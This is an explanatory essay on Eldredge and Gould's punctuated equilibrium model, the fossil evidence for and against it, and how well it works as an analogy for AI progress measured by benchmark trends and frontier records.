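# Punctuated equilibrium as an analogy for discontinuous AI progress

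## What did Eldredge and Gould propose, and what is borrowed from it?

Punctuated equilibrium is a model of evolution in which a species changes little for most of its existence and most change happens in geologically short episodes of speciation, when one species splits into two. The paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed it in *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972) as a new way of reading the fossil record. They called the long periods of little change stasis. During stasis, a species' form fluctuates but shows no lasting net change. A punctuation is the short episode of rapid change between two periods of stasis.

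Paleontologists still argue about how well the model fits the fossils, but it has become a common metaphor outside biology, including among writers on technology. Some people cite it when they argue about whether artificial intelligence will improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. People who borrow the model usually take the shape of its graph, a flat line with a steep rise in it. They tend to leave out the 1972 proposal's mechanism and its particular sense of the word "sudden".

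### Phyletic gradualism and the missing fossils

Eldredge and Gould called the view they opposed phyletic gradualism. In this view, an ancestral population turns into a new species slowly and evenly, and the change involves most or all of the population across most or all of its range. If species form this way, a collector working up through the rock layers at a good site should find a long series of intermediate forms, each barely distinguishable from the one below.

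Collectors rarely found such series. In 1859 Darwin argued that so much of the evidence had disappeared that gradual change looked abrupt in the fossil record, and paleontologists were still giving that explanation in 1970. Eldredge and Gould objected that it made gradualism almost impossible to refute, since a smooth series counted in its favour and a gap counted only as missing rock. One of their examples was a 1970 study of fossil snails in which Neef found an apparent jump in the lineage and judged that a pause in sedimentation was the likely cause. According to Eldredge and Gould, Neef cited no evidence from the rocks or the geography that favoured this explanation over the alternative, that more advanced snails had moved in from nearby.

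Darwin probably did not hold the view that Eldredge and Gould attacked. Theobald (2001), in *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)*, notes that "gradualism" can mean either that evolution proceeds by small steps from one generation to the next or that it proceeds at a slow and constant rate. Darwin insisted on small steps, but Theobald quotes him writing in a later edition of the *Origin of Species* that the periods in which species changed were probably short compared with those in which they stayed the same. This is a fair correction to the history, but it does less to undermine Eldredge and Gould's account of their own profession, because they could quote textbooks from 1900 to 1960 that presented unbroken fossil series as the ideal evidence of evolution.

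### A new species at the edge of the range

The alternative did not come from fossils. Eldredge and Gould took a theory that most biologists already accepted, allopatric speciation, and asked what it would leave behind in the rocks. The biologist Ernst Mayr had developed it from the study of living animals. ("Allopatric" means "in another homeland".)

The process begins when a small population becomes isolated at the edge of the species' range and stops interbreeding with the rest. Prothero explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium at Twenty* that a new variant has a much better chance of taking over in a small population, because constant interbreeding in a large one swamps it before it can spread. The founders may also happen to carry an unusual sample of the species' genes. Conditions at the edge differ from those at the centre, so natural selection is also strong. The isolated population changes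 quickly, and most of the difference between it and its parent species builds up early, while it is still small and adjusting to local conditions.

Eventually the two groups diverge so far that they could no longer interbreed if they met, and they are now separate species. Many new species presumably die out where they arose, but a successful one spreads, sometimes back into its ancestors' territory, where it may live beside the parent species or replace it. Once established, it enters its own period of stasis.

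A geologist digging at one site in the middle of the old range finds the parent species in layer after layer, its average measurements fluctuating without a lasting trend. Then the new species appears, fully formed. The transitional animals lived elsewhere, in a small area and for a short time, so their fossils are unlikely to be found. The sudden change records when the new species arrived at the site. Eldredge and Gould therefore argued in their paper that "many breaks in the fossil record are real."

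This reading makes predictions that gradualism does not. Two related species should differ most when the younger one first appears in the fossil record, rather than diverging gradually through later layers. A species should also vary more from place to place than from one layer to the next at the same site.

### Trilobites and land snails

Eldredge and Gould each supplied a case. Eldredge's was *Phacops rana*, a trilobite (an extinct marine arthropod) that lived in North America in the Middle Devonian, nearly 400 million years ago. Its eye lenses are arranged in vertical columns, and the number of columns best distinguishes one population from another. In the shallow seas that covered the continent's interior, trilobites with 17 columns replaced those with 18, and trilobites with 15 later replaced those with 17. Someone who looked only at fossils from the interior could take this for a slow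 reduction with the intermediate stages missing.

The rocks farther east are evidence against that. In central New York, at the edge of the animal's known range, Eldredge found an early sample in which some individuals had 18 columns, others had a partly reduced first column and a few lacked it altogether. Every later specimen from New York and the neighbouring Appalachian states had 17 or fewer. So for a long time, 17-column trilobites lived in the east while 18-column trilobites lived in the interior. The eastern form moved inland only after the interior populations had disappeared, apparently when the seas withdrew. The change to 15 columns followed the same pattern. Another variable population appeared in New York, and the new form then spread across the interior too quickly for the rock layers to resolve. The overlap is the strongest part of the case, because the interior species cannot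 have slowly turned into a form that already existed in the east.

Gould's example was a land snail, *Poecilozonites bermudensis*, over the last 300,000 years on Bermuda. Its main lineage consisted of an eastern and a western stock with different colour bands. Both shifted back and forth in several features as the climate changed, but they did not gradually diverge from each other. From time to time, snails appeared that kept the thin, pale, wide shell of a juvenile into adulthood. Gould concluded that these were four separate offshoots rather than one continuous line. The colour bands are good evidence for part of this conclusion. At one stratigraphic level, the juvenile-looking snails in the east and west each had the colour bands of their local stock, which is hard to explain unless each group arose locally.

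The snails can also easily be read as a case of gradual change. The three eastern offshoots show a steady increase through time on a graph of one measurement of the shell's opening, but on a graph of a growth ratio, the changes within two of them run opposite to the overall trend. Eldredge and Gould conceded that neither graph was conclusive. They also conceded that little in the shells supports counting the fourth offshoot as separate, which they did because of where and when it lived.

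Eldredge and Gould thought that full genetic isolation had probably not occurred in either example, so their theory about the origin of species rested on what may have been subspecies. They argued that the mode of evolution was the same in either case. They also acknowledged that their picture was as much a preconception as the one they attacked, and that little hard evidence supported either. The two examples show that the same fossils can be interpreted differently when geography is considered, but not how often that interpretation is correct.

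### How sudden is "sudden"?

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a species lasts 5 million years and does all its changing in the first 50,000. That period is 1% of its existence, so the average rate of change during it is 100 times what it would be if the change were spread evenly over all 5 million years. In a cliff face, the period may occupy a single layer or none. Yet 50,000 years is 50,000 generations for an animal that breeds once a year, and still 5,000 for one with a generation every ten years. A shell that grew 20% wider over 50,000 generations would have widened by an average of four millionths of its original width per generation, too little for anyone watching to notice.

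Gould's own figures make the episode shorter still. In a 1981 essay quoted by TalkOrigins, an online archive on the creationism dispute, Gould put speciation at thousands or tens of thousands of years and called that a "geological microsecond". According to an earlier essay quoted there, the average fossil invertebrate species lasts five to ten million years, so ten thousand years would be 0.1% to 0.2% of its duration. Prothero's estimate for speciation is even lower, at a few hundred to a thousand years. The proportion is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred, but on all these figures the change takes many generations for most animals.

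That separates the model from saltation, the idea that a new form can arise by a leap in one generation. Gould and Eldredge (1977) tried to head off early confusion between the two in *Punctuated equilibria*, a sequel with the same main title, which described speciation as "geologically instantaneous, even if tolerably continuous in ecological time". Theobald also quotes the sequel's statement that the model represents "no departure from Darwinian mechanisms". Some readers still took Gould for a saltationist, partly because he wrote a sympathetic essay about the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt, who did believe in such leaps. Theobald points out that the essay never mentions punctuated equilibrium.

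### The pattern and its cause

Eldredge (2024), in *Reflections on punctuated equilibria*, summarizes the model as allopatric speciation, which is a process, plus stasis, which is an observation. He and Gould differed in emphasis from the start. In a comment printed with Gould's *The Pattern of Life's History* (2001), Eldredge recalled thinking that the early papers were more about "mode", how evolution happens, while Gould thought they were more about "tempo", its speed.

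The pattern (long stasis, then rapid change) and the proposed cause (speciation in small, isolated populations) are separate claims, and either could be true without the other. A whole species might change quickly when the climate shifts and then stop changing, without ever splitting. Or new species might form at the margins of a species' range, as Mayr described, and keep changing steadily afterwards.

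The claim that stasis exists has stayed the same, but its explanation has changed. In 1972 Eldredge and Gould suggested that species regulate themselves through genetic and developmental systems that resist disturbance. Eldredge now explains stasis mainly by geography. A widespread species consists of many partly separate populations living under different conditions, so their local changes tend to cancel out. When the climate changes, a species usually follows its habitat before it adapts to a new one.

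The biological cause does not carry over directly to AI, because machines do not interbreed and no gene flow keeps an industry stable. Someone who borrows only the pattern can describe past change but has no reason, so far, to expect another burst. To borrow the cause as well, they would have to say what corresponds to the isolated population, what keeps everything else stable, and how the new form spreads.

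### Takeoff, jumps and rates

In the dispute about AI, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A discontinuity is an advance well above the earlier trend, and its size is given by how many years of past progress it equals. A level jump is a sudden rise in the measured quantity, while a rate change is a change in how fast that quantity grows, without a sudden rise.

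On an imaginary test, the best AI system scores 20, and the top score has risen by 2 points a year for years. In one future, a new system scores 40 overnight, and progress then resumes at the old pace. This level jump of 20 points is a discontinuity equal to ten years of past progress. In another future, there is no jump, but the score starts rising by 6 points a year.

| Years from now | Old trend | Level jump | Rate change |
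|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20, then 40 overnight | 20 |
| 1 | 22 | 42 | 26 |
| 3 | 26 | 46 | 38 |
| 5 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

After five years, both futures reach the same score, far above the old trend, but people living through them would have had very different amounts of warning. Some writers on AI also call an abrupt rate change a discontinuity, which is a good reason for writers to say which meaning they intend each time they use the word.

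A punctuation in the fossil record can look like a level jump or a temporary rate change. At a site in the middle of the range, it is a level jump because one form replaces another between two layers. In the isolated population where the change took place, it is a temporary rate change that lasts thousands of generations. How finely someone can date the samples determines which pattern they see. Between punctuations a species shows no net change, whereas AI in this example was already improving, so a jump has to stand out from an existing upward trend.

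Progress can also be uneven but slow, or fast but consistent with its earlier trend. Suppose some measure of AI ability keeps doubling, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, going from eight years to four, two, one and finally six months. The last doubling adds as much as all the earlier progress combined, but the curve has no sudden jump, and a forecaster who had noticed the pattern could have predicted that doubling. Such a takeoff would be fast and continuous. Slightly less powerful systems would precede very powerful ones, though perhaps by only a few months.

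## How well has the model held up against the fossils?

Researchers can test three parts of the model separately: whether stasis is the normal state of a species, whether change is quick when it comes, and whether it comes at speciation. The 1972 paper had too few trilobites and snails to settle any of this, so paleontologists looked for longer series of fossils with smaller gaps, then disagreed about what they had found. Reviewers' conclusions depended heavily on which fossils they trusted. In 1995 Erwin and Anstey tabulated 58 published cases, classifying 32 as gradual change (some with periods of stasis) and 26 as punctuation, as Cheetham (2014) recounts in *Jeremy Jackson, Bryozoa, and the Punctuated Equilibrium Debate*. Four years later Jackson and Cheetham excluded more than half of those cases because the rock layers were not good enough. Using stricter standards, they found punctuated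 change in 29 of 31 species of bottom-dwelling sea invertebrates.

### Bryozoans in the Caribbean, trilobites in Wales

The best-known case in the model's favour is *Metrarabdotos*, a genus of bryozoans (small colonial sea animals with hard skeletons). In *Tempo of evolution in a Neogene bryozoan* (1986), Cheetham measured many skeletal characters in closely spaced successive populations and compared nine ancestral species with their descendants. He wanted to test whether the rate of change within a species, if sustained for long enough, could account for the difference between that species and the next. In all nine comparisons, the rate within species was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In at least seven, the ancestor survived after its descendant appeared, so the ancestor cannot simply have turned into the descendant. Cheetham had been sceptical of punctuated equilibrium and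 had designed the tests to make gradualism hard to reject.

Any such result may be circular. Paleontologists identify fossil species by their form, so if a lineage changes quickly without splitting, they may name a new species and count a speciation that never happened. Cheetham first sorted the *Metrarabdotos* fossils into four species, and accepted 13 only after the biologist Jeremy Jackson asked whether each distinct form might be a separate species. The two then tested whether they could identify living bryozoan species by their skeletons. They raised 450 offspring from known mothers in a common environment, and used skeletal measurements to assign all but nine to the mother's species. Enzymes from another 402 colonies showed genetic differences between the same groups. This is good evidence that skeletons can identify bryozoan species, although the living animals belonged to three other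 genera because living *Metrarabdotos* are scarce.

The finding is now disputed. Voje and colleagues concluded in 2018 that 41% of the *Metrarabdotos* data did not fit their statistical model of stasis well. In 2020 they reanalysed the part of the data they considered usable and found no difference between rates of evolution at splits and rates within species. The earlier result depended partly on how Cheetham's team handled missing measurements and combined different kinds of trait. Lieberman and Strotz (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, object that the 2018 paper required a series to pass four tests at once, which makes false rejections likely, and that it had disclaimed using those tests to reject a model. Their objection to the 41% figure is reasonable, but it does not address the comparison of rates.

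The standard counterexample to the model is a series of trilobites from central Wales. In *Parallel gradualistic evolution of Ordovician trilobites*, Sheldon (1987) examined about 15,000 specimens covering roughly three million years. As many as eight lineages gained ribs on the tail shield over that time, with intermediate forms and temporary reversals. Earlier workers had placed the two ends of most lineages in different species and, in one case, in different genera. A collector who could sample only a few layers might therefore have reported one species abruptly replacing another.

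The reversals suggest that the rib counts may have been wandering rather than following a trend. But if the eight lineages had wandered independently, the chance of their rib counts all ending higher than they started, or all lower, would be 1 in 128. The lineages shared a sea, so they were probably not independent. This weakens the calculation, but the parallel change still doesn't look like an accident.

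### Turning the dispute into a test

Neither case shows how common its pattern is, and paleontologists could interpret the same graph differently. *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (Hunt, 2006) set out a way to compare these interpretations as statistical models.

In a random walk, a trait's average value changes by a random step in each interval, and the steps have mean μ and variance σ². After *n* steps, the expected change is *n*μ, with variance *n*σ². A walk with nonzero μ is directional, which is the closest match to phyletic gradualism. If μ is zero, the walk is unbiased, so the trait has no preferred direction but can still end up far from where it began. In stasis, the trait's average value scatters independently around a fixed value, so its expected distance from that value does not grow with time.

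Suppose a shell starts at 20 mm and the random part of each change has a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. The three models then make different predictions.

| Model | Rule for each interval | Length after 100 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Directional walk | Add a random step averaging 0.05 mm | 25 mm, give or take 1 mm |
| Unbiased walk | Add a random step averaging zero | 20 mm, give or take 1 mm |
| Stasis | Draw a fresh value around 20 mm | 20 mm, give or take 0.1 mm |

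For each fossil series, Hunt calculates how probable the measurements are under each model with its best-fitting parameters, then penalises models with more parameters. The basic score is −2 log *L* + 2*K*, where *L* is that probability and *K* is the number of parameters. Lower scores are better, and a correction for small samples increases the penalty.

One team described change in the trilobite *Flexicalymene* as pulsed, while a critic of punctuated equilibrium cited the same data as gradual. Hunt's course slides, *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, compare the support for different models of that change. A model with one punctuation gets 50.5% of the support, an unbiased walk 37.5%, a directional walk 11.9% and simple stasis essentially none. The punctuation model has the most support, but the result is not conclusive.

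Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, applied the three basic models to 251 series from 53 lineages. An unbiased random walk fit best in 49% of the series, stasis in 46%, and a directional walk in only 5%. Body-size traits were less likely to show stasis than shape traits. Several series often came from the same lineage, so the 251 results are not independent, but directional change this rare cannot be the normal course of evolution within a species.

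*Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015) covered a larger set of 709 series and added models with punctuations or a switch from one pattern to another. Directional change rose to 13%, because the new approach was better at detecting noisy trends. Uniform stasis was the best model in 38% of series, and 63% included stasis for at least part of their length. When a series had many samples, the complex models did overwhelmingly better, so the neat labels in the 2007 survey may be partly a result of having few samples per series. Different traits in the same series also shifted at different times. They should have shifted together more often if species usually changed as a unit in one short burst.

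Whether 38% or 46% counts against the claim that stasis dominates depends on the definition of stasis. Lieberman and Strotz point out that Eldredge and Gould required only that the oldest and youngest members of a species be statistically indistinguishable, not that variation be normally distributed around a steady mean, so many of Hunt's unbiased random walks would qualify. Voje has argued that repeated back-and-forth movements can add up to substantial evolution. Lieberman and Strotz reply that a baseball runner who takes a 15-foot lead and returns to first base three times has covered 90 feet, the distance to second base, but is still at first.

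They are right about the original definition, and net change is the relevant measure for explaining how one species comes to differ from another. But the looser definition has a drawback. In Hunt's data, sampling error accounted for an average of 44% of the variation in a trait. With measurements that noisy, a failure to tell the oldest fossils from the youngest may mean only that the samples were too small.

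### How quickly does the change happen?

*Evidence for punctuated gradualism in the Late Neogene Globorotalia tumida lineage* (Malmgren, Berggren and Lohmann, 1983) seemed to show rapid change without speciation in foraminifera, single-celled plankton whose shells accumulate on the sea floor. The team analysed shell outlines through ten million years of Indian Ocean sediment, sampling every 5,000 to 15,000 years around the transition they were studying and about every 200,000 years elsewhere. The shells fluctuated without net change from 10.4 to 5.6 million years ago, changed over the next 600,000 years into a new form, *Globorotalia tumida*, and have stayed much the same since.

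Malmgren and colleagues saw no sign that the lineage had split, and the 600,000-year change was too slow to count as a punctuation. By the definition they used, a punctuation should take less than 1% of the new species' duration, and this change took about 12%. They called the pattern punctuated gradualism, meaning long stasis interrupted by relatively rapid change in an unbranched lineage.

Their example did not hold up well. Hull and Norris (2009), in *Evidence for abrupt speciation in a classic case of gradual evolution*, found a third species among the shells, with a different shape and coiling direction from the ancestor. This third species had dominated the population for 414,000 years just before *G. tumida* appeared. *G. tumida* itself arose within 44,000 years, just under 1% of five million years, apparently by splitting from another species. The best example of rapid change without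 splitting therefore turned out to be a fairly good example of punctuated equilibrium, though nothing rules out rapid change without splitting in some other lineage.

Fossil sticklebacks show fast change in much finer detail. Researchers sampled about 5,000 fish at a resolution of 250 years from lake sediments with countable yearly layers. The fish lost much of their bony armour after they entered the lake. Earlier tests had failed to detect natural selection because they looked for a steady trend. Hunt and colleagues fitted a model in which a population moves quickly towards the best form for its surroundings and slows down as it gets there. This model fit the data conclusively better than a random walk, even though the implied differences in fitness were only around 1 to 5% or less. Hunt notes that with coarser sampling, the same episode would look like a jump between two samples.

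Missing rock can also produce a false jump. Hohmann, Koelewijn, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, simulated evolving lineages and the sediments that would record them. Rare, long gaps distorted the record more than the total amount of missing time did. They made steady directional change look punctuated, while stasis still looked like stasis. The old gradualist argument that rock is missing therefore casts some doubt on individual punctuations, but very little on stasis. In the same simulations, the standard tests often failed to identify the true pattern even without gaps, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on model fitting. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, adds that Hunt's directional model can understate or overstate a trend when measurement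 errors are large.

### Does the change happen when species split?

The claim that most change happens when lineages split is the hardest to test, because few fossil sites record a lineage as it divides. Researchers have to estimate the change within species and the difference between related species, then work out how much of that difference is left to attribute to the split. Hunt tried this in 2013 with *Poseidonamicus*, a genus of small deep-sea crustaceans, using 51 populations from 14 lineages. He estimated that one measure of shape had changed almost entirely at speciation and another almost entirely within species. For the second measure and for body size, the margins of error on the share of change at speciation ran from almost none to nearly all.

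Supporters also cite evidence that is less direct. In *Why the punctuational model of evolution is valid* (2025), Stanley argues that early mammal species lasted much too long for slow change within them to have produced the new families that appeared in brief intervals. Stanley also predicts that groups with few speciations should have changed little, and finds that so-called living fossils fit this prediction. The mammal argument is effective against slow, steady transformation, but weaker against the possibility that a species stays the same for a long time and then changes quickly without splitting.

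Biologists can also test the model without fossils, by comparing DNA. Suppose two living species descend from an ancestor that lived ten million years ago, one through twelve known splits and the other through three. If DNA changes at a steady rate, both should have accumulated about the same number of changes. If each split adds a burst of changes, the species with twelve splits behind it should have more. Pagel, Venditti and Meade used this logic in 2006 and attributed about 22% of DNA changes to bursts when species split and the rest to gradual change.

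The method has a known weakness, which biologists call the node-density artefact. When a site in the DNA changes twice, the later change can hide the earlier one, and researchers detect more of these hidden changes in parts of the tree where they have sampled many species. Those parts also contain more known splits, so the number of splits can correlate with path length even without a real burst. Pagel and colleagues devised a check for the artefact, which tests whether the relation between splits and path length is close to a straight line. *Punctuational evolution is pervasive in distal site metastatic colonization* (2025) applied a similar test to 26 lineages of cancer cells. Bursts seemed to appear in 18 of them, but 8 of those 18 also showed the artefact.

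Even a clean result would give limited support to Eldredge and Gould, because their claim was about physical form, and species can look alike but differ greatly in their DNA. If 22% is about right, most genetic change still happens between splits.

### The quarrel with the population geneticists

Some biologists accepted much of the fossil pattern but denied that it needed a new theory. Richard Dawkins argued in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that no serious Darwinian believed evolution had a constant speed, so Eldredge and Gould had refuted a view their opponents didn't hold. He did allow that they made one radical claim, that stasis is something special and not just the slow end of a continuous range of speeds.

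The geneticists Charlesworth, Lande and Slatkin made the more technical case in 1982. Ordinary selection can hold a trait steady for a long time and then shift it quickly when conditions change, even in a population that never splits. Living species often carry enough genetic variation to respond quickly to strong selection. The geneticist Jerry Coyne, in *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (2021), attacks the role the theory gives to small founding populations. Biologists have repeatedly forced species through extreme bottlenecks, sometimes down to two individuals, and have never seen even the beginning of a reproductive barrier.

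Gould and Eldredge had already said they were not proposing a new mechanism. They replied that although evolutionary theory allowed for stasis, no one had expected so much of it on that basis, and that paleontologists had discarded the evidence by treating unchanged fossils as missing data. They also argued in 1977 that gradual change within species was too rare and too slow to produce the major events of evolution. In their view, a long-term trend such as increasing size would come mostly from some species surviving and splitting more often than others.

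The geneticists have the stronger argument about mechanism. Biologists have mostly abandoned the idea that founding a small population disrupts a stable genetic system, and Gould had abandoned it too by the end of his career. Gould and Eldredge had a better case about stasis, because even if selection could keep a species the same, only fossils could show how often it does.

### Why would a species stay the same for so long?

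The simplest explanation for stasis is stabilising selection. If animals with medium-sized shells survive best, selection removes those with large or small shells, and the average stays the same. But climates, predators and food supplies change over a million years, so the best size should change too. Stasis would then require these conditions to fluctuate within limits. Hunt and colleagues tested a version of this idea by simulating traits that adapted to a long record of past temperatures. With realistic settings, the simulation reproduced important features of the fossil surveys, including frequent stasis, so continual adaptation can leave a record that shows little net change.

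The biologist Douglas Futuyma proposed another explanation in 1987, in which local changes disappear when populations mix again. For example, snails on a cold hillside might evolve thicker shells. If the climate shifts a few thousand years later, snails from the valley may move in and interbreed with them until the thicker shell is gone. If the hillside snails had already become a separate species, they could have kept their thick shells and spread elsewhere. Speciation would then preserve changes that began for other reasons. Gould welcomed the idea because it explains why lasting change is linked to splitting without requiring splitting to cause the change. The idea is hard to test directly because the lost populations were small and short-lived and would rarely leave fossils.

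### Where the experts stand

Paleontologists now widely accept that stasis is common and that sustained change in one direction is rare. Few would defend either of the 1972 pictures, gradualism or punctuated equilibrium, as a universal rule. In *Approaches to Macroevolution*, Jablonski (2017) classifies lineages by how fast they change and whether they split, and reports that the fossil record contains every combination, as well as lineages that switch from one combination to another.

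Experts still disagree about whether stasis is the usual condition or only a frequent one, and the answer depends partly on how stasis is defined. They disagree more about whether change is concentrated at speciation. Lieberman and Strotz consider this well supported, which is too confident given the reanalysis of *Metrarabdotos* and the margins of error for *Poseidonamicus*. Bursts at speciation probably occur, but nobody has yet measured what share of evolutionary change they account for across the fossil record.

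## Does technology, including AI, advance in long pauses and short bursts?

By 1990, economists and management scholars were using punctuated equilibrium to describe technology. Few people dispute that technical progress is uneven, but punctuated equilibrium also requires that a technology stay nearly the same between bursts. Researchers who looked for that pattern, in AI and elsewhere, have mostly measured something else.

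### What the borrowers took from biology

In *Punctuated Equilibria and Technological Progress*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1990) distinguished macroinventions, which are radical ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, which are small steps that improve an existing technique. In this analogy, a technique corresponds to a species, and a macroinvention starts a new one. Stasis begins when the small improvements run out. The analogy has no close counterpart to the isolated population, and an invention without clear precedent looks more like saltation, which Gould and Eldredge said they were not proposing.

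Anderson and Tushman (1990), in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, studied the cement, glass and minicomputer industries. In their account, a breakthrough opens a period of competition between designs. Eventually one design becomes dominant, and firms return to gradual refinement. In the analogy, the design corresponds to a species and the period of refinement to stasis, although products keep improving during refinement and a species in stasis does not. Isolation is missing here too, because the rival designs compete in the same market.

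*The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (Levinthal, 1998) draws the closest analogy to the biology. An existing technology enters a new use, often with little technical change at first. Buyers there want different things and may have more money to spend, so the technology changes fast. The technology as developed for one use corresponds to a species, the new use to isolation, and the slow development that continues in the old use to stasis. Levinthal's main example is radio, which began as laboratory equipment for studying electromagnetic waves and moved into telegraphy, telephony and broadcasting. A technology that matures in its new use can also spread back into older ones, much as a successful species can return to its ancestors' territory.

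These accounts are based on the histories of particular inventions and industries. Like the first trilobite and snail studies of punctuated equilibrium, they show that the pattern can occur but not how common it is.

### Frontier records in nine fields

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure the pattern. Yin and Wang collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine datasets. These cover superconductors, protein structures, AI, computational biomedicine, two series of data science contests, programming contests, Formula 1 racing and laboratory experiments in which people took turns improving a wheel. The AI data come from Papers with Code, a website that tracked benchmark results, and include 10,439 algorithms for 385 tasks. For each task, Yin and Wang put the attempts in order and marked each result that beat all earlier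 ones as a frontier record.

Yin and Wang found that most attempts fall within a few very long waits between records. Luck alone would produce this apparent stasis. If every attempt is a random draw and nobody learns anything, the best of the first 200 attempts is as likely to be in the first hundred as in the second. So after 100 attempts, there is an even chance that the next 100 bring no record, and after 10,000 attempts, there is an even chance that the next 10,000 bring none. Yin and Wang acknowledge that random search explains the long waits, and they base their case for a new model on two other findings.

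If every attempt were a random draw, attempt number *n* would have a 1 in *n* chance of setting a record, and the total number of records would grow only as fast as the natural logarithm of *n*. If every attempt had the same chance of setting a record, the total would grow in proportion to *n*. In all nine datasets, the number of records grew at a pace between these two rates.

The other finding is that records come in clusters. The longer a task has gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tends to be. Tasks in the same field also differ far more in their number of records than they would if records arrived independently. Part of this could be because some tasks are easier to improve on than others. Pooling such tasks makes records look clustered, even if records on each task arrive at random.

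### Radical resets and small refinements

Yin and Wang explain their findings with a simple model. A solution has many components, each with a score between 0 and 1. With some fixed probability, an inventor makes a radical reset and draws new random scores for all the components. Otherwise the inventor takes the best existing solution and redraws the score of only one component. When that component improves, the solution sets a record and the search moves on to the next component.

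The first redraw of a fresh component has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the existing score. If it fails, the existing score is the better of two draws, so the next attempt has a 1 in 3 chance, and if that fails too, the one after has a 1 in 4 chance. Records cluster because each failure lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds, while a success moves the search to a fresh component, where the chance is 1 in 2 again.

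The number of records follows from the same odds. The chance of still waiting after *k* tries is 1/(*k* + 1). Adding up these chances over *n* attempts gives an average wait of roughly ln *n*, so *n* attempts should yield about *n*/ln *n* records. If every attempt is a refinement, 10,000 attempts should yield about 1,090 records, since ln *n* is about 9.2. If half the attempts were radical resets, the formula would give about 540 records from refinements and only about five from resets. The formula describes how the count grows but does not predict it exactly.

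The table compares this with luck alone and with a hypothetical field where every attempt has a 1 in 5 chance of setting a record.

| Attempts | Luck alone (ln *n*) | Refinement (*n*/ln *n*) | Fixed 1 in 5 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 22 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 145 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1,090 | 2,000 |

The AI tasks average 27 attempts each. With so few attempts, the three patterns differ by only a few records, so they are hard to distinguish on any single task. Averaging over 385 tasks helps, but AI still accounts for only about 0.15% of the solutions in the study, while contests on the data science site Kaggle account for 85%.

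Treating these results as evidence of punctuated equilibrium has bigger problems. Yin and Wang measure pauses in attempts, not years. If the number of attempts researchers in a field make doubles every year, a pause of 1,000 attempts takes half as long each year, so what looks like a long stasis on this scale could be over in weeks. A curve of the best result so far will also always have steps, because it stays flat until someone beats the record. For example, a runner who gets slightly faster every week, but whose times vary from day to day, will set personal bests at irregular intervals.

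Records of any size also count equally, so a 0.01% gain has the same weight as a doubling. To test whether most technological change happens in the bursts, someone would have to add up the sizes of the gains.

In the programming contests Yin and Wang studied, everyone could at first see and build on the leading solution, but the organisers later hid all solutions for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed ones over the same interval. The 1972 theory proposes that isolation speeds up change, but it slowed these programmers down. The comparison is inexact because most records in the model are small refinements, and Yin and Wang expect closed settings to rely more on rare leaps. They suggest that secrecy at AI companies has similar effects, but they tested the idea only on contests.

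### Five eras of AI

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) applies the biological model to the whole history of AI. It divides that history into early theory (1943–1956), symbolic AI (1956–1986), statistical methods (1986–2012), deep neural networks (2012–2017) and generative AI (since 2017). The events that mark the boundaries are, in order, a conference, the collapse of the market for expert systems, a neural network's success at image recognition, and the introduction of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

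Baciak and colleagues chose these boundaries by judgment and do not measure how little changed between them. They also split the current era, but no other, into four epochs. They then cite the shrinking gaps, from decades between eras to a few years between epochs, as the signature of punctuated equilibrium. But anyone who divides the recent past more finely than the distant past will find shrinking gaps. The 1972 model also does not predict that punctuations should become more frequent over time.

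They do propose a way to detect a punctuation. It occurs when the diversity of AI systems in use grows faster than some critical rate. They measure diversity with Shannon entropy, which is zero when everyone uses one system and rises as use spreads over many. But they neither set the critical rate nor calculate the entropy, and the test would miss some obvious upheavals. If users spread evenly over ten systems all moved to a single new one, entropy would fall from 2.3 to zero, so the test would not detect a punctuation.

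Regulation is the proposed counterpart to isolation. A model that suits European rules may differ from one that suits Chinese rules, so the two could grow more different over time. This might explain why AI systems diversify, but not why progress would pause.

### The change of pace in 2024

Baciak and colleagues' best quantitative evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

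In its original analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit had growth of 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The date of the change is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Baciak and colleagues treat the near-doubling in growth rate as the pattern that punctuated equilibrium predicts. Because the two lines had to meet, the analysis could not have found a sudden jump in the scores themselves.

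Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted later data. On three measures, the best fit was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Their scores started higher and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

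Trend lines that Epoch AI fitted to data collected in September 2026 show the size of that initial jump. Earlier models gained about 6 points a year, and reasoning models gained about 14. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their trend line is 4.7 points above the earlier one, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. This estimate is rough because individual models scatter widely around both lines. By June 2026, the newer trend had reached about 162, while the old one would have reached about 144. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of that difference, and the faster pace accounts for the rest.

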